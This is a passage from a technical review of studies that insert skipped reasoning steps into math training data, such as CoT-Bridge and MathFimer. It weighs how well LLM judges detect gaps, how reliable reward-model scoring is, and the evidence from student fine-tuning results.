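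Two of those three proofs concerned a matrix described only as positive semi-definite. They invert its diagonal entries, which can be zero in such a matrix, but experts in the area assume the entries are positive. The third proof relied on a property that specialists assume for a certain kind of group, and the method accepted the proof once Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

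The checker and the experts would therefore mark different gaps in the same proof, and both sets of marks would be defensible. A useful test set would need a stated intended reader, gap annotations from several people for each solution, and a published rate of agreement between them. It should also include solutions in which the annotators found no gaps, so that a repair model can be penalized for adding unnecessary steps. CoT-Bridge's insertion counts currently measure only how often it adds steps, but if it scored well on such a test, they would become credible estimates of how many gaps the datasets contain.

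### Judges that pass incomplete solutions

Language models often grade other models' solutions, so it matters whether they notice a missing step without special training. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four models worked solutions in three forms: intact, with a required computational step deleted, or with an invented supporting fact. Each model had to judge whether the answer followed.

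| Judge | Rejected, intact | Rejected, fact invented | Rejected, step deleted | Passed, step deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 21.3% | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 7.3% | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 29.3% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

The judges accepted between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Qwen2.5-3B's result is uninformative because it labeled 148 of 150 items valid. Gemma-4-26B's result is the most interesting because it rejected nearly a third of the solutions with invented facts but was hardly more likely to reject a solution with a missing step than an intact one.

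Madiraju cautions that the judges were asked whether the answer follows, not whether the solution shows every step. Passing a solution is defensible if a reader can work out the deleted step from the rest. Under the amended definition of a gap, the judges had to assess soundness (S), while the deletion may have affected only the level of detail (D). The results show that these judges are insensitive to omissions under an ordinary grading question, not that they accept invalid reasoning. All four judges are also small, with at most 26 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better.

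The wording of the task probably matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues told their prompted models that steps might be missing, and on the reconstruction above, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B reported a gap in 48% of solutions. The judge of the same family and size rejected only 8% of solutions with a deletion. These results come from different solutions, and most of the gaps the prompted model reported were in the wrong places, so asking directly may lead a model to report more gaps without making it much better at finding them. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 research proofs correctly when the prompt asked for "any flaws or nontrivial gaps", but suspects that the model had learned from published discussion of the problems.

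Omissions may also be harder to detect than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, points out that a judge can cite the text of a false claim but has no text to cite for an omission. A panel that checked possible problems in the notes confirmed 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses and 6.1% of the alleged omissions.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in an even simpler task, where models see an original document and a shortened copy and list what is missing. According to the clinical study, placeholder markers at the gaps recover much of the lost performance. A judge can't use this remedy, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the gaps are. *AbsenceBench* cautions that its test doesn't cover omitted reasoning steps, which are harder in one respect because there is no original to compare with.

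### The quality of inserted text

Without reference text for natural gaps, researchers have mostly graded the inserted steps for correctness. Xu and colleagues used the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Source of inserted steps | MetaMathQA, 0.9 or above | MetaMathQA, below 0.1 | NuminaMath, 0.9 or above | NuminaMath, below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoT-Bridge | 94.85% | 0.71% | 83.51% | 2.08% |
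| Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B, prompted | 80.78% | 2.39% | 53.45% | 14.81% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, prompted | 76.24% | 5.84% | 56.80% | 13.12% |

CoT-Bridge's steps score much better than the others, especially on the harder dataset. Even so, the scoring model rated 2.08% of its NuminaMath insertions, nearly 34,000 steps, as almost certainly wrong.

The scores don't measure mathematical quality alone. On NuminaMath, the 7-billion-parameter general model had more high-scoring steps than the 72-billion-parameter one, which is much better at mathematics. The scoring model and the model from which Xu and colleagues trained CoT-Bridge are also both from the Qwen2.5-Math family, so the scoring model may give higher scores to that family's way of writing.

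Fatahi Bayat and colleagues saw a larger mismatch with a related scoring model, a process reward model. Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini solved 30.0% of their competition problems and GPT-5 solved 67.5%, but GPT-4.1-mini's process-reward score was 93.0 and GPT-5's was 57.5. The researchers link this to the trouble process reward models have with long, complex chains. They also warn that these models can miss skipped derivations because they judge steps without a view of the whole solution. A language model that finds a minimum by numerical search can score well on each step without ever proving that the value is the minimum.

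Xu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 grade 1,000 pairs of original and repaired solutions from each dataset. The average grade rose from 7.85 to 8.44 out of ten on MetaMathQA and from 7.49 to 8.22 on NuminaMath. These grades cover whole solutions, but DeepSeek-R1 was told to reward planning, detailed elaboration and a supported conclusion, so added text could raise a grade without filling a gap. A fairer comparison would include solutions padded with true but unnecessary remarks. The order of the two solutions could also bias the grades. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues shuffle the order in their comparisons to avoid this, but Xu and colleagues don't mention doing so.

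People have checked far fewer steps. Two of MathFimer's authors reviewed 100 examples from a dataset it had expanded, and Yan and colleagues report 94% agreement between the steps they marked correct and the steps with a process-reward score above 0.8. This figure measures how well the scores match the reviewers' judgments, not how many steps were correct. Some of the agreement would be expected by chance, because about 90% of MathFimer's steps score above 0.8. If the reviewers had accepted 95% of steps regardless of score, agreement would still have been 86%. The reviewers found some low-scoring steps valid and helpful, so the scores may be too harsh in places. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a robust way to verify inserted steps and that errors could build up over several rounds.

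None of these checks shows that an inserted step was needed. For example, a model could add "8 + 8 = 16, so no sum is larger than 16" before the line with 15 + 1 in the short dice solution. The statement is true, relevant and easy to verify, and a process reward model would probably score it near 1, but it doesn't explain where the 15 comes from.

A better check would test whether the inserted line lets a reader follow a next step, such as "15 + 1", that they couldn't follow without it. Researchers could approximate this by measuring how much probability a small student model assigns to the next step with and without the line. But this measure would miss the difference between stating "there are 15 possible sums" and showing the full count, because both would make "15 + 1" equally predictable. The statement alone wouldn't show a student that had counted 14 where it went wrong.

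## Whether training on repaired chains improves a model

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two student models on the original and repaired versions of two datasets. For all four combinations of model and dataset, training on the chains repaired by CoT-Bridge gave a higher average score on six mathematical tests than training on the originals.

| Student | Dataset | Original chains | Repaired chains | Gain | Gain without AMC23 |
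| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B | MetaMathQA | 33.09 | 34.44 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | NuminaMath-CoT | 43.87 | 49.74 | 5.87 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MetaMathQA | 42.55 | 45.91 | 3.36 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath-CoT | 52.87 | 56.26 | 3.39 | 1.6 |

The last column leaves out AMC23, whose 40 problems count as much towards the average as GSM8K's 1,319. Llama's AMC23 score on NuminaMath rose from 20.00 to 35.63, which is about six more problems solved and accounts for 2.6 of the 5.87 points. The researchers averaged four outputs per problem, but at a sampling temperature of zero the outputs were nearly identical, so averaging removed little noise.

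Llama's gain on NuminaMath is still spread across several tests. Its score rose by more than five points on MATH500 and on a set of Chinese college-entrance questions, by about four on two harder tests, and by one on GSM8K.

The choice of dataset matters more than the repair. Switching from the original MetaMathQA to the original NuminaMath raised both student models' scores by over ten points. But repair did help where the original dataset barely had. Qwen scored 42.05 with four worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, 42.55 after fine-tuning on the original MetaMathQA, and 45.91 after fine-tuning on the repaired version.

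### Distilled solutions, reinforcement learning and logic

Repair also helped with solutions that a model had written. Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B solve the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. A student model trained on those solutions averaged 55.23, and one trained on the same solutions with CoT-Bridge's insertions averaged 58.25. When they instead sampled four solutions per question and kept the correct ones, the student averaged 60.44 without repair and 61.81 with it. Sampling more solutions and checking the answers therefore added 5.2 points, and repair added another 1.4.

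They then continued training the two NuminaMath versions of Qwen with reinforcement learning. The model trained on the original chains finished at 60.88, and the one trained on the repaired chains finished at 63.98. Reinforcement learning roughly preserved the second model's lead, which was 3.39 points before this stage and 3.10 after it. The researchers also tested both models on MATH500 at 28 points during the run, and the second model was ahead every time, by 0.2 to 5.6 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single test, but it could still be due to chance differences between the two fine-tuning runs that produced the starting models.

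Gains were smaller and less even on five tests of logical reasoning. After training on NuminaMath, Llama's average rose from 52.61 to 55.60 with repaired chains, and Qwen's rose from 50.06 to 51.05. Part of the gain comes from better-formed output, since answers that the marking tool couldn't read counted as errors, and these fell by half a point for Llama and a third of a point for Qwen.

The two student models moved in opposite directions on one test, FOLIO, where Llama gained 5.92 points and Qwen lost 2.96. The scores are consistent with a test of 135 questions, in which case Llama answered eight more questions correctly and Qwen four fewer.

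### Results with MathFimer

Yan and colleagues tested larger students, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They ran one round of MathFimer over five datasets and trained four students on each. The table gives the students' average scores on four tests after training on the original chains and, in brackets, the change when they were trained on the repaired chains instead. GSM8K+MATH contains the 15,000 training solutions from those two datasets, and MathInstruct contains 188,000 solutions from various sources.

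| Student | GSM8K+MATH | MathInstruct | MetaMathQA | NuminaMath-CoT | ScaleQuestMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B | 27.31 (+2.41) | 27.75 (+3.77) | 38.56 (+0.29) | 46.75 (+1.89) | 52.57 (+0.58) |
| Llama3.1-70B | 44.12 (+2.63) | 44.24 (+2.56) | 48.36 (+0.90) | 60.45 (+0.63) | 64.10 (−0.18) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.32 (+0.27) | 52.72 (+0.43) | 61.83 (+4.65) | 50.26 (−0.36) | 62.31 (+4.67) |
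| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 61.12 (+3.48) | 58.39 (+1.57) | 52.71 (+4.43) | 68.09 (+0.08) | 68.21 (+0.35) |

Eighteen of the twenty changes are positive, and the average is about 1.8 points. But half of them are smaller than one point, and a change that small could easily be due to chance.

These scores may be noisier than the paper's description suggests. Yan and colleagues describe each score as an average over 16 outputs per problem, but every GSM8K score in their main results corresponds to a whole number of correct answers (67.55%, for example, is 891 out of 1,319). Averages over 16 outputs would seldom do that, so the scores probably come from a single output or a single combined verdict per problem.

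Some of the baselines are also hard to believe. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 52.71 when trained on the original MetaMathQA, nine points below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the same data. It also scored lower than when it was trained on GSM8K+MATH, a much smaller dataset from which MetaMathQA derives. The 4.43-point gain from repair is therefore measured against a run in which something probably went wrong. Even with the repaired data, the larger model scored below the smaller model trained on the original.

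The 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on NuminaMath has a similar problem. It scored 17.33 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Xu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 33.04 after training on the same dataset. The two teams sampled and marked answers differently, but that can hardly explain why a larger model from the same family scored about half as much.

Low baselines also appear outside mathematics. Yan and colleagues trained a repair model on general reasoning data, used it to expand a dataset of logic problems, and tested the students on five benchmarks. The Qwen2.5-7B student gained between 9 and 23 points on each. But when trained on the unexpanded data, it had scored lower than the Qwen2.5-1.5B student on three of the five. On one logic test, it scored 46.63 and the smaller student scored 64.49. The smaller student, whose baseline looks normal, gained between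 1 and 5 points from the expanded data. In another experiment, a student trained on the original MathInstruct scored 24.32 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference where guessing gives 25. Training on expanded chains raised the score to 38.95, which may mean that the student learned to give answers in a usable form.

The reinforcement learning result is more encouraging, because the lead from repaired chains grew. Llama3.1-8B trained on GSM8K+MATH chains that MathFimer had filled in scored 5.5 points higher on GSM8K and 4.4 points higher on MATH than the same model trained on the original chains. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the leads were 7.6 and 5.1 points.

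### Steps at random positions

A repaired chain has fewer gaps than the original, but it is also longer and includes steps written by a model that may know more mathematics than the student. Any of these differences could raise the student's score.

If filling gaps is what helps, it should matter where the new steps go. CoT-Bridge-Random, the variant that writes a step wherever it is told to, gives a way to check. Xu and colleagues ran it at randomly chosen positions and compared the results with CoT-Bridge and with two general models that they prompted to find and fill gaps. These are the changes in the six-test average relative to the original chains:

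| Student and dataset | CoT-Bridge | Random positions | Prompted 72B model | Prompted 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MetaMathQA | +1.35 | −0.03 | −1.98 | −2.11 |
| Llama, NuminaMath | +5.87 | +4.63 | +4.54 | +2.88 |
| Qwen, MetaMathQA | +3.36 | +1.82 | +2.27 | +1.49 |
| Qwen, NuminaMath | +3.39 | +0.64 | +1.50 | +0.41 |

*Mind the Gap* emphasises the bottom row, where inserting steps at random positions gave a gain of 0.64 points and CoT-Bridge gave 3.39. In the second row, however, random insertions raised Llama's score from 43.87 to 48.50, four fifths of CoT-Bridge's gain. Averaged over the four rows, random insertions gave 1.8 points and CoT-Bridge 3.5, so inserting steps without looking for gaps produced about half of the gain.

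AMC23 distorts this table too. In the first row, Llama's 1.98-point loss with the 72-billion-parameter model's insertions comes from AMC23, where its score fell from 17.50 to 2.50, a difference of six problems. On the other five tests, its gain averaged 0.6 points. In the bottom row, leaving out AMC23 turns the random method's small gain into a loss of 0.7 points. Without AMC23, CoT-Bridge still beats random positions in every row, by 0.4 to 2.3 points, which is decent evidence that the position of the inserted steps matters.

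Random insertion can still fill real gaps, however, so it differs from padding. If a chain has eight places where a step could go and two of them are gaps, a random choice hits a gap a quarter of the time. At the other places, the model has still been told that something is missing and will usually add something relevant. The half of the gain that remains with random insertion may therefore include some real repairs. The comparison is also incomplete because Xu and colleagues give the number of inserted steps for the other three methods but not for this one.

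If filling in steps helps by making solutions more complete, datasets with more missing steps should benefit more. ScaleQuestMath served as CoT-Bridge's model of complete reasoning, so filling it in should achieve little. In the MathFimer results, three of the four students gained almost nothing from this, and one of those three lost slightly. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 4.67 points, its largest improvement on any dataset. Both Llama students gained less than a point from MetaMathQA, into which CoT-Bridge inserted nearly two steps per solution. It is hard to rank the datasets by completeness in a way that fits all of these results.

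### Longer chains

If repairing chains helped only by supplying missing steps, the benefit should level off once the chains are complete. Yan and colleagues ran MathFimer on two datasets three times, feeding each round's output into the next, and trained Llama3.1-8B on every version.

| Rounds | GSM8K+MATH: four-test average | MathInstruct: four-test average | MathInstruct: tokens per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
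| 0 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 273 |
| 1 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 435 |
| 2 | 31.9 | 34.8 | not reported |
| 3 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 1,229 |

Scores rose in every round, though by less in the third than in the first two. By then the average MathInstruct solution had grown from 10 steps to 61, which very few readers would need for problems that are mostly at school level.

In one example of what the later rounds add, Betty has half of the 100 dollars that a wallet costs, her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The original solution has three lines: Betty starts with 50, the grandparents give 30, and she needs 100 − 50 − 30 − 15 = 5. After two rounds, the parents' 15 dollars, the calculation of the grandparents' 30, and the calculation of the final 5 each appear twice. One line introduces the grandparents' gift and ends with "so:", but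 the next line is about the parents. Some of the new text is useful, such as the running total of 95 dollars, but much of it is repetition that a better filter would have removed.

Longer chains could help even when the added steps are redundant, because a student trained on them will probably write longer solutions in the test and so do more computation before it answers. Yan and colleagues regard this as part of the purpose of expanding steps. But adding computation isn't the same as repairing a gap, and a developer could add it in other ways, for example by letting the student answer several times and taking the most common answer.

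Another possible cause is that the models trained on the original chains had too little training. Yan and colleagues pack several solutions into each training sequence of about 8,000 tokens and use a batch size of 128 for MathInstruct. If the batch size counts packed sequences, as it usually does, one pass through the original MathInstruct takes about 49 updates. The version with three rounds of filling has 4.5 times as many tokens and takes about 220. For GSM8K+MATH, which uses smaller batches, one pass takes about 15 updates with the original chains and 48 after three rounds of filling. Too little training on the original chains would also help explain why MathFimer did more for Llama on the two smallest datasets than on the other three.

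This objection applies less to the main CoT-Bridge experiments. Xu and colleagues don't mention packing, and if each batch holds 128 solutions regardless of length, training on the original and repaired datasets takes the same number of updates. They also found in preliminary tests that more passes through the data didn't improve results.

Neither paper reports a length-matched control. One such control would separate the effect of the repairs from that of extra training by training a student on the original chains for as many updates as the student trained on the repaired chains. Another would test whether extra text alone explains the gain by inserting true but useless remarks into the original chains, with the same total length as the repairs.

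Another MathFimer experiment partly answers the question about text. Yan and colleagues trained a second version of their smallest repair model on MetaMathQA instead of NuminaMath and used both versions to expand the same data for Llama3.1-8B.

| Repair model's training data | GSM8K+MATH: GSM8K score | GSM8K+MATH: MATH score | MathInstruct: GSM8K score | MathInstruct: MATH score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
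| No repair | 67.55 | 18.32 | 67.78 | 18.74 |
| MetaMathQA | 66.98 | 19.48 | 69.14 | 20.14 |
| NuminaMath | 73.09 | 22.76 | 73.01 | 21.84 |

Both repair models inserted a step between every pair of neighbouring steps, subject to the same filter, but the one trained on MetaMathQA hardly helped. If only length mattered, both should have helped about equally. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the two expanded datasets, so the MetaMathQA model may have written shorter steps or had more of them rejected by the filter. Unless the difference in length was very large, the content of the inserted steps must matter.

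### A stronger teacher

The difference between those two repair models fits the idea that repair is partly distillation. NuminaMath is a much better training set than GSM8K+MATH or MathInstruct. Llama3.1-8B scored 46.75 after training directly on NuminaMath, compared with about 27 or 28 after training on either of the others. A repair model trained on NuminaMath can pass on some of its content and style through the steps it adds.

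To separate this effect from that of filling, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on NuminaMath and had it write entirely new solutions to the questions in three datasets. This teacher has the same starting model and the same source of training data as MathFimer-7B. The results for MathInstruct, with Llama3.1-8B as the student, were:

| Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | Four-test average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
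| Original | 67.78 | 18.74 | 27.8 |
| Original, one round of filling | 75.21 | 22.90 | 31.5 |
| Original, three rounds of filling | 83.32 | 28.16 | 36.2 |
| New solutions from the teacher | 83.32 | 35.90 | 39.6 |
| New solutions, one round of filling | 86.20 | 37.88 | 41.4 |

Replacing the solutions improved the model more than repairing them. Three rounds of filling in skipped steps matched the new solutions on GSM8K but scored almost eight points lower on MATH. If a model is good enough to repair a weak dataset, having it solve the problems from scratch apparently works better, at least when the developer can discard wrong answers.

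Filling skipped steps in the new solutions still improved results, by an average of 1.7 points for GSM8K+MATH, 1.8 for MathInstruct and 2.0 for MetaMathQA. Here the repair model had no more knowledge than the source of the solutions, so the gain is unlikely to come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model. The remaining explanations are the added detail and the extra length and training updates that come with it.

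The size of the repair model made little difference. With repairs from models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama3.1-8B averaged 29.8, 29.7 and 30.1 on GSM8K+MATH, and 30.2, 31.5 and 31.1 on MathInstruct. Yan and colleagues conclude that filling in steps doesn't need a large model. The result is weaker evidence about the role of the teacher than it seems, because even the smallest repair model was probably better at math than Llama. It was made from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is far ahead of Llama3.1-8B on MATH500 before any fine-tuning. All three repair models could therefore have passed on knowledge that Llama lacked.

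A cleaner test uses students at least as capable as the repair model. The repair model, MathFimer-7B, was made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B is far larger. Across the five datasets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 1.9 points on average and Qwen2.5-Math-72B gained 2.0, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama's 1.8. Taken at face value, these gains are the strongest evidence that repair does more than pass on a stronger model's knowledge. However, most of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain comes from two datasets, and nearly half of the larger model's gain comes from MetaMathQA, where its baseline looks faulty.

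Results from prompted models are some further evidence against a simple teacher effect. The 72-billion-parameter general model is good at mathematics, but its insertions helped less than CoT-Bridge's in all four of Xu and colleagues' comparisons. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern with smaller models. They prompted general models to make the solutions in GSM8K+MATH more detailed by inserting steps without changing the existing ones. Insertions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the student's average by 1.1 and 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 for MathFimer-7B, and insertions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lowered it by 0.6.

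Specialised training clearly helps a repair model, but it may do so by giving the model better material to pass on. CoT-Bridge learned from ScaleQuestMath solutions. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B directly on ScaleQuestMath, it averaged 52.57, compared with 46.75 for NuminaMath and 38.56 for MetaMathQA. Some of what CoT-Bridge adds to NuminaMath and MetaMathQA could therefore be the style of ScaleQuestMath, a better dataset. Xu and colleagues could have checked this by training students on ScaleQuestMath itself, or on a mixture of it and the unrepaired data, but they report neither.

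### How much the scores vary between runs

Neither paper reports repeated training runs, so neither directly measures how much a student's score depends on luck. Xu and colleagues provide indirect evidence from runs in which they removed some of CoT-Bridge's insertions, by position or by reward-model score, and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For each dataset, four of the six reduced versions keep at least 93% of the insertions, so training on them nearly repeats the main experiment.

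The table gives the gain over the student of the original chains:

| Insertions used | MetaMathQA, six tests | MetaMathQA, without AMC23 | NuminaMath, six tests | NuminaMath, without AMC23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +3.4 | +2.5 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| All but those scored below 0.1 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| All but those scored below 0.3 | +3.9 | +2.4 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| All but those scored below 0.5 | +1.8 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
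| All but those at the end | +2.6 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| All but those at the beginning | +2.6 | +2.9 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| All but those in the middle | +1.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

The clearest sign of noise is the effect of removing the closing steps from NuminaMath. They make up only 2% of the insertions, but removing them lowered the student's score almost as much as removing all the middle ones. Taken literally, this would mean that the closing steps produce nine tenths of the benefit of repair and the other 98% of the insertions produce almost nothing. Excluding AMC23 makes the result stranger, because removing the closing steps then lowers the score more than removing the middle ones does, and leaves the student 1.6 points below one trained on the unrepaired data.

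Xu and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of insertion have a positive effect. Differences between training runs explain the numbers better.

Raising the filtering cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 on MetaMathQA removed another 4,629 insertions, which can affect at most 1.2% of the solutions, yet the student's average fell from 46.40 to 44.34. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model scores some steps wrongly and that even low-scoring steps can have value for training. That may be true, but a two-point drop after changing about one solution in a hundred also suggests that the average can move by that much on its own.

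Averaging the first five rows, as rough repeats, gives a better estimate of the gains than any single row. For MetaMathQA, the gains average 3.0 points on all six tests and 2.1 without AMC23. All are positive, so Qwen's improvement on MetaMathQA is probably real.

For NuminaMath, the average gain across the same five rows is 2.0 points with AMC23 and 0.3 without it. On AMC23, all five students scored 9 to 13 points higher than the student trained on the original chains, a difference of four or five problems. Repair may help especially with contest problems. Or the student trained on the original chains may have had an unlucky run on AMC23, which would inflate all five gains because they are measured against that same run.

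There are no such near-repeats for Llama's gain of 5.87 points on NuminaMath, but the gain is larger than the variation with Qwen. All four ways of inserting steps into NuminaMath improved Llama's score, by between 2.9 and 5.9 points. Either adding steps of almost any kind to this dataset helps Llama, or the single run on the original chains happened to score low. The difference between CoT-Bridge and inserting steps at random positions is 1.24 points in this setting, which is too small to interpret alone.

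Yan and colleagues also filtered the inserted steps by reward-model score, using their smallest repair model on GSM8K+MATH. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of the steps raised the student's GSM8K score from 73.09 to 74.14 and its MATH score from 22.76 to 24.12. Removing the lowest-scoring three tenths gave 72.38 and 21.66, slightly worse than no filter. A useful filter would produce this pattern, since most of the inserted steps had high scores and deeper cuts discard good material. But the changes are around one point, and each comes from one training run.

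### Students that already reason at length

The student models in both papers date from 2024 and learned from short solutions. Even after three rounds of filling, MathInstruct's solutions averaged about 1,200 tokens. Modern reasoning models learn from chains many times that length.

Yan and colleagues expect MathFimer to help less with chains like DeepSeek-R1's, which already contain enough detail, but they didn't test this. The deletion experiments on long chains support their guess, because randomly deleting steps did little harm to students of DeepSeek-R1. MathFimer might help more with chains in the style of gpt-oss, where deletion did more harm.

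Filling in skipped steps can also help very small student models. One of the two in *Learning What to Learn* did much worse when the method stopped expanding large jumps.

Long chains also pose a problem for both repair models because they sometimes abandon one idea and start on another. The steps on either side of such a change have no logical connection, but no step is missing between them. Yan and colleagues warn that MathFimer may insert incoherent text into reasoning that branches or revises itself. CoT-Bridge can leave such places alone, but it learned what a complete chain looks like from solutions that go straight to the answer. It might therefore treat every change of direction as a gap and write a transition that was not part of the original reasoning.
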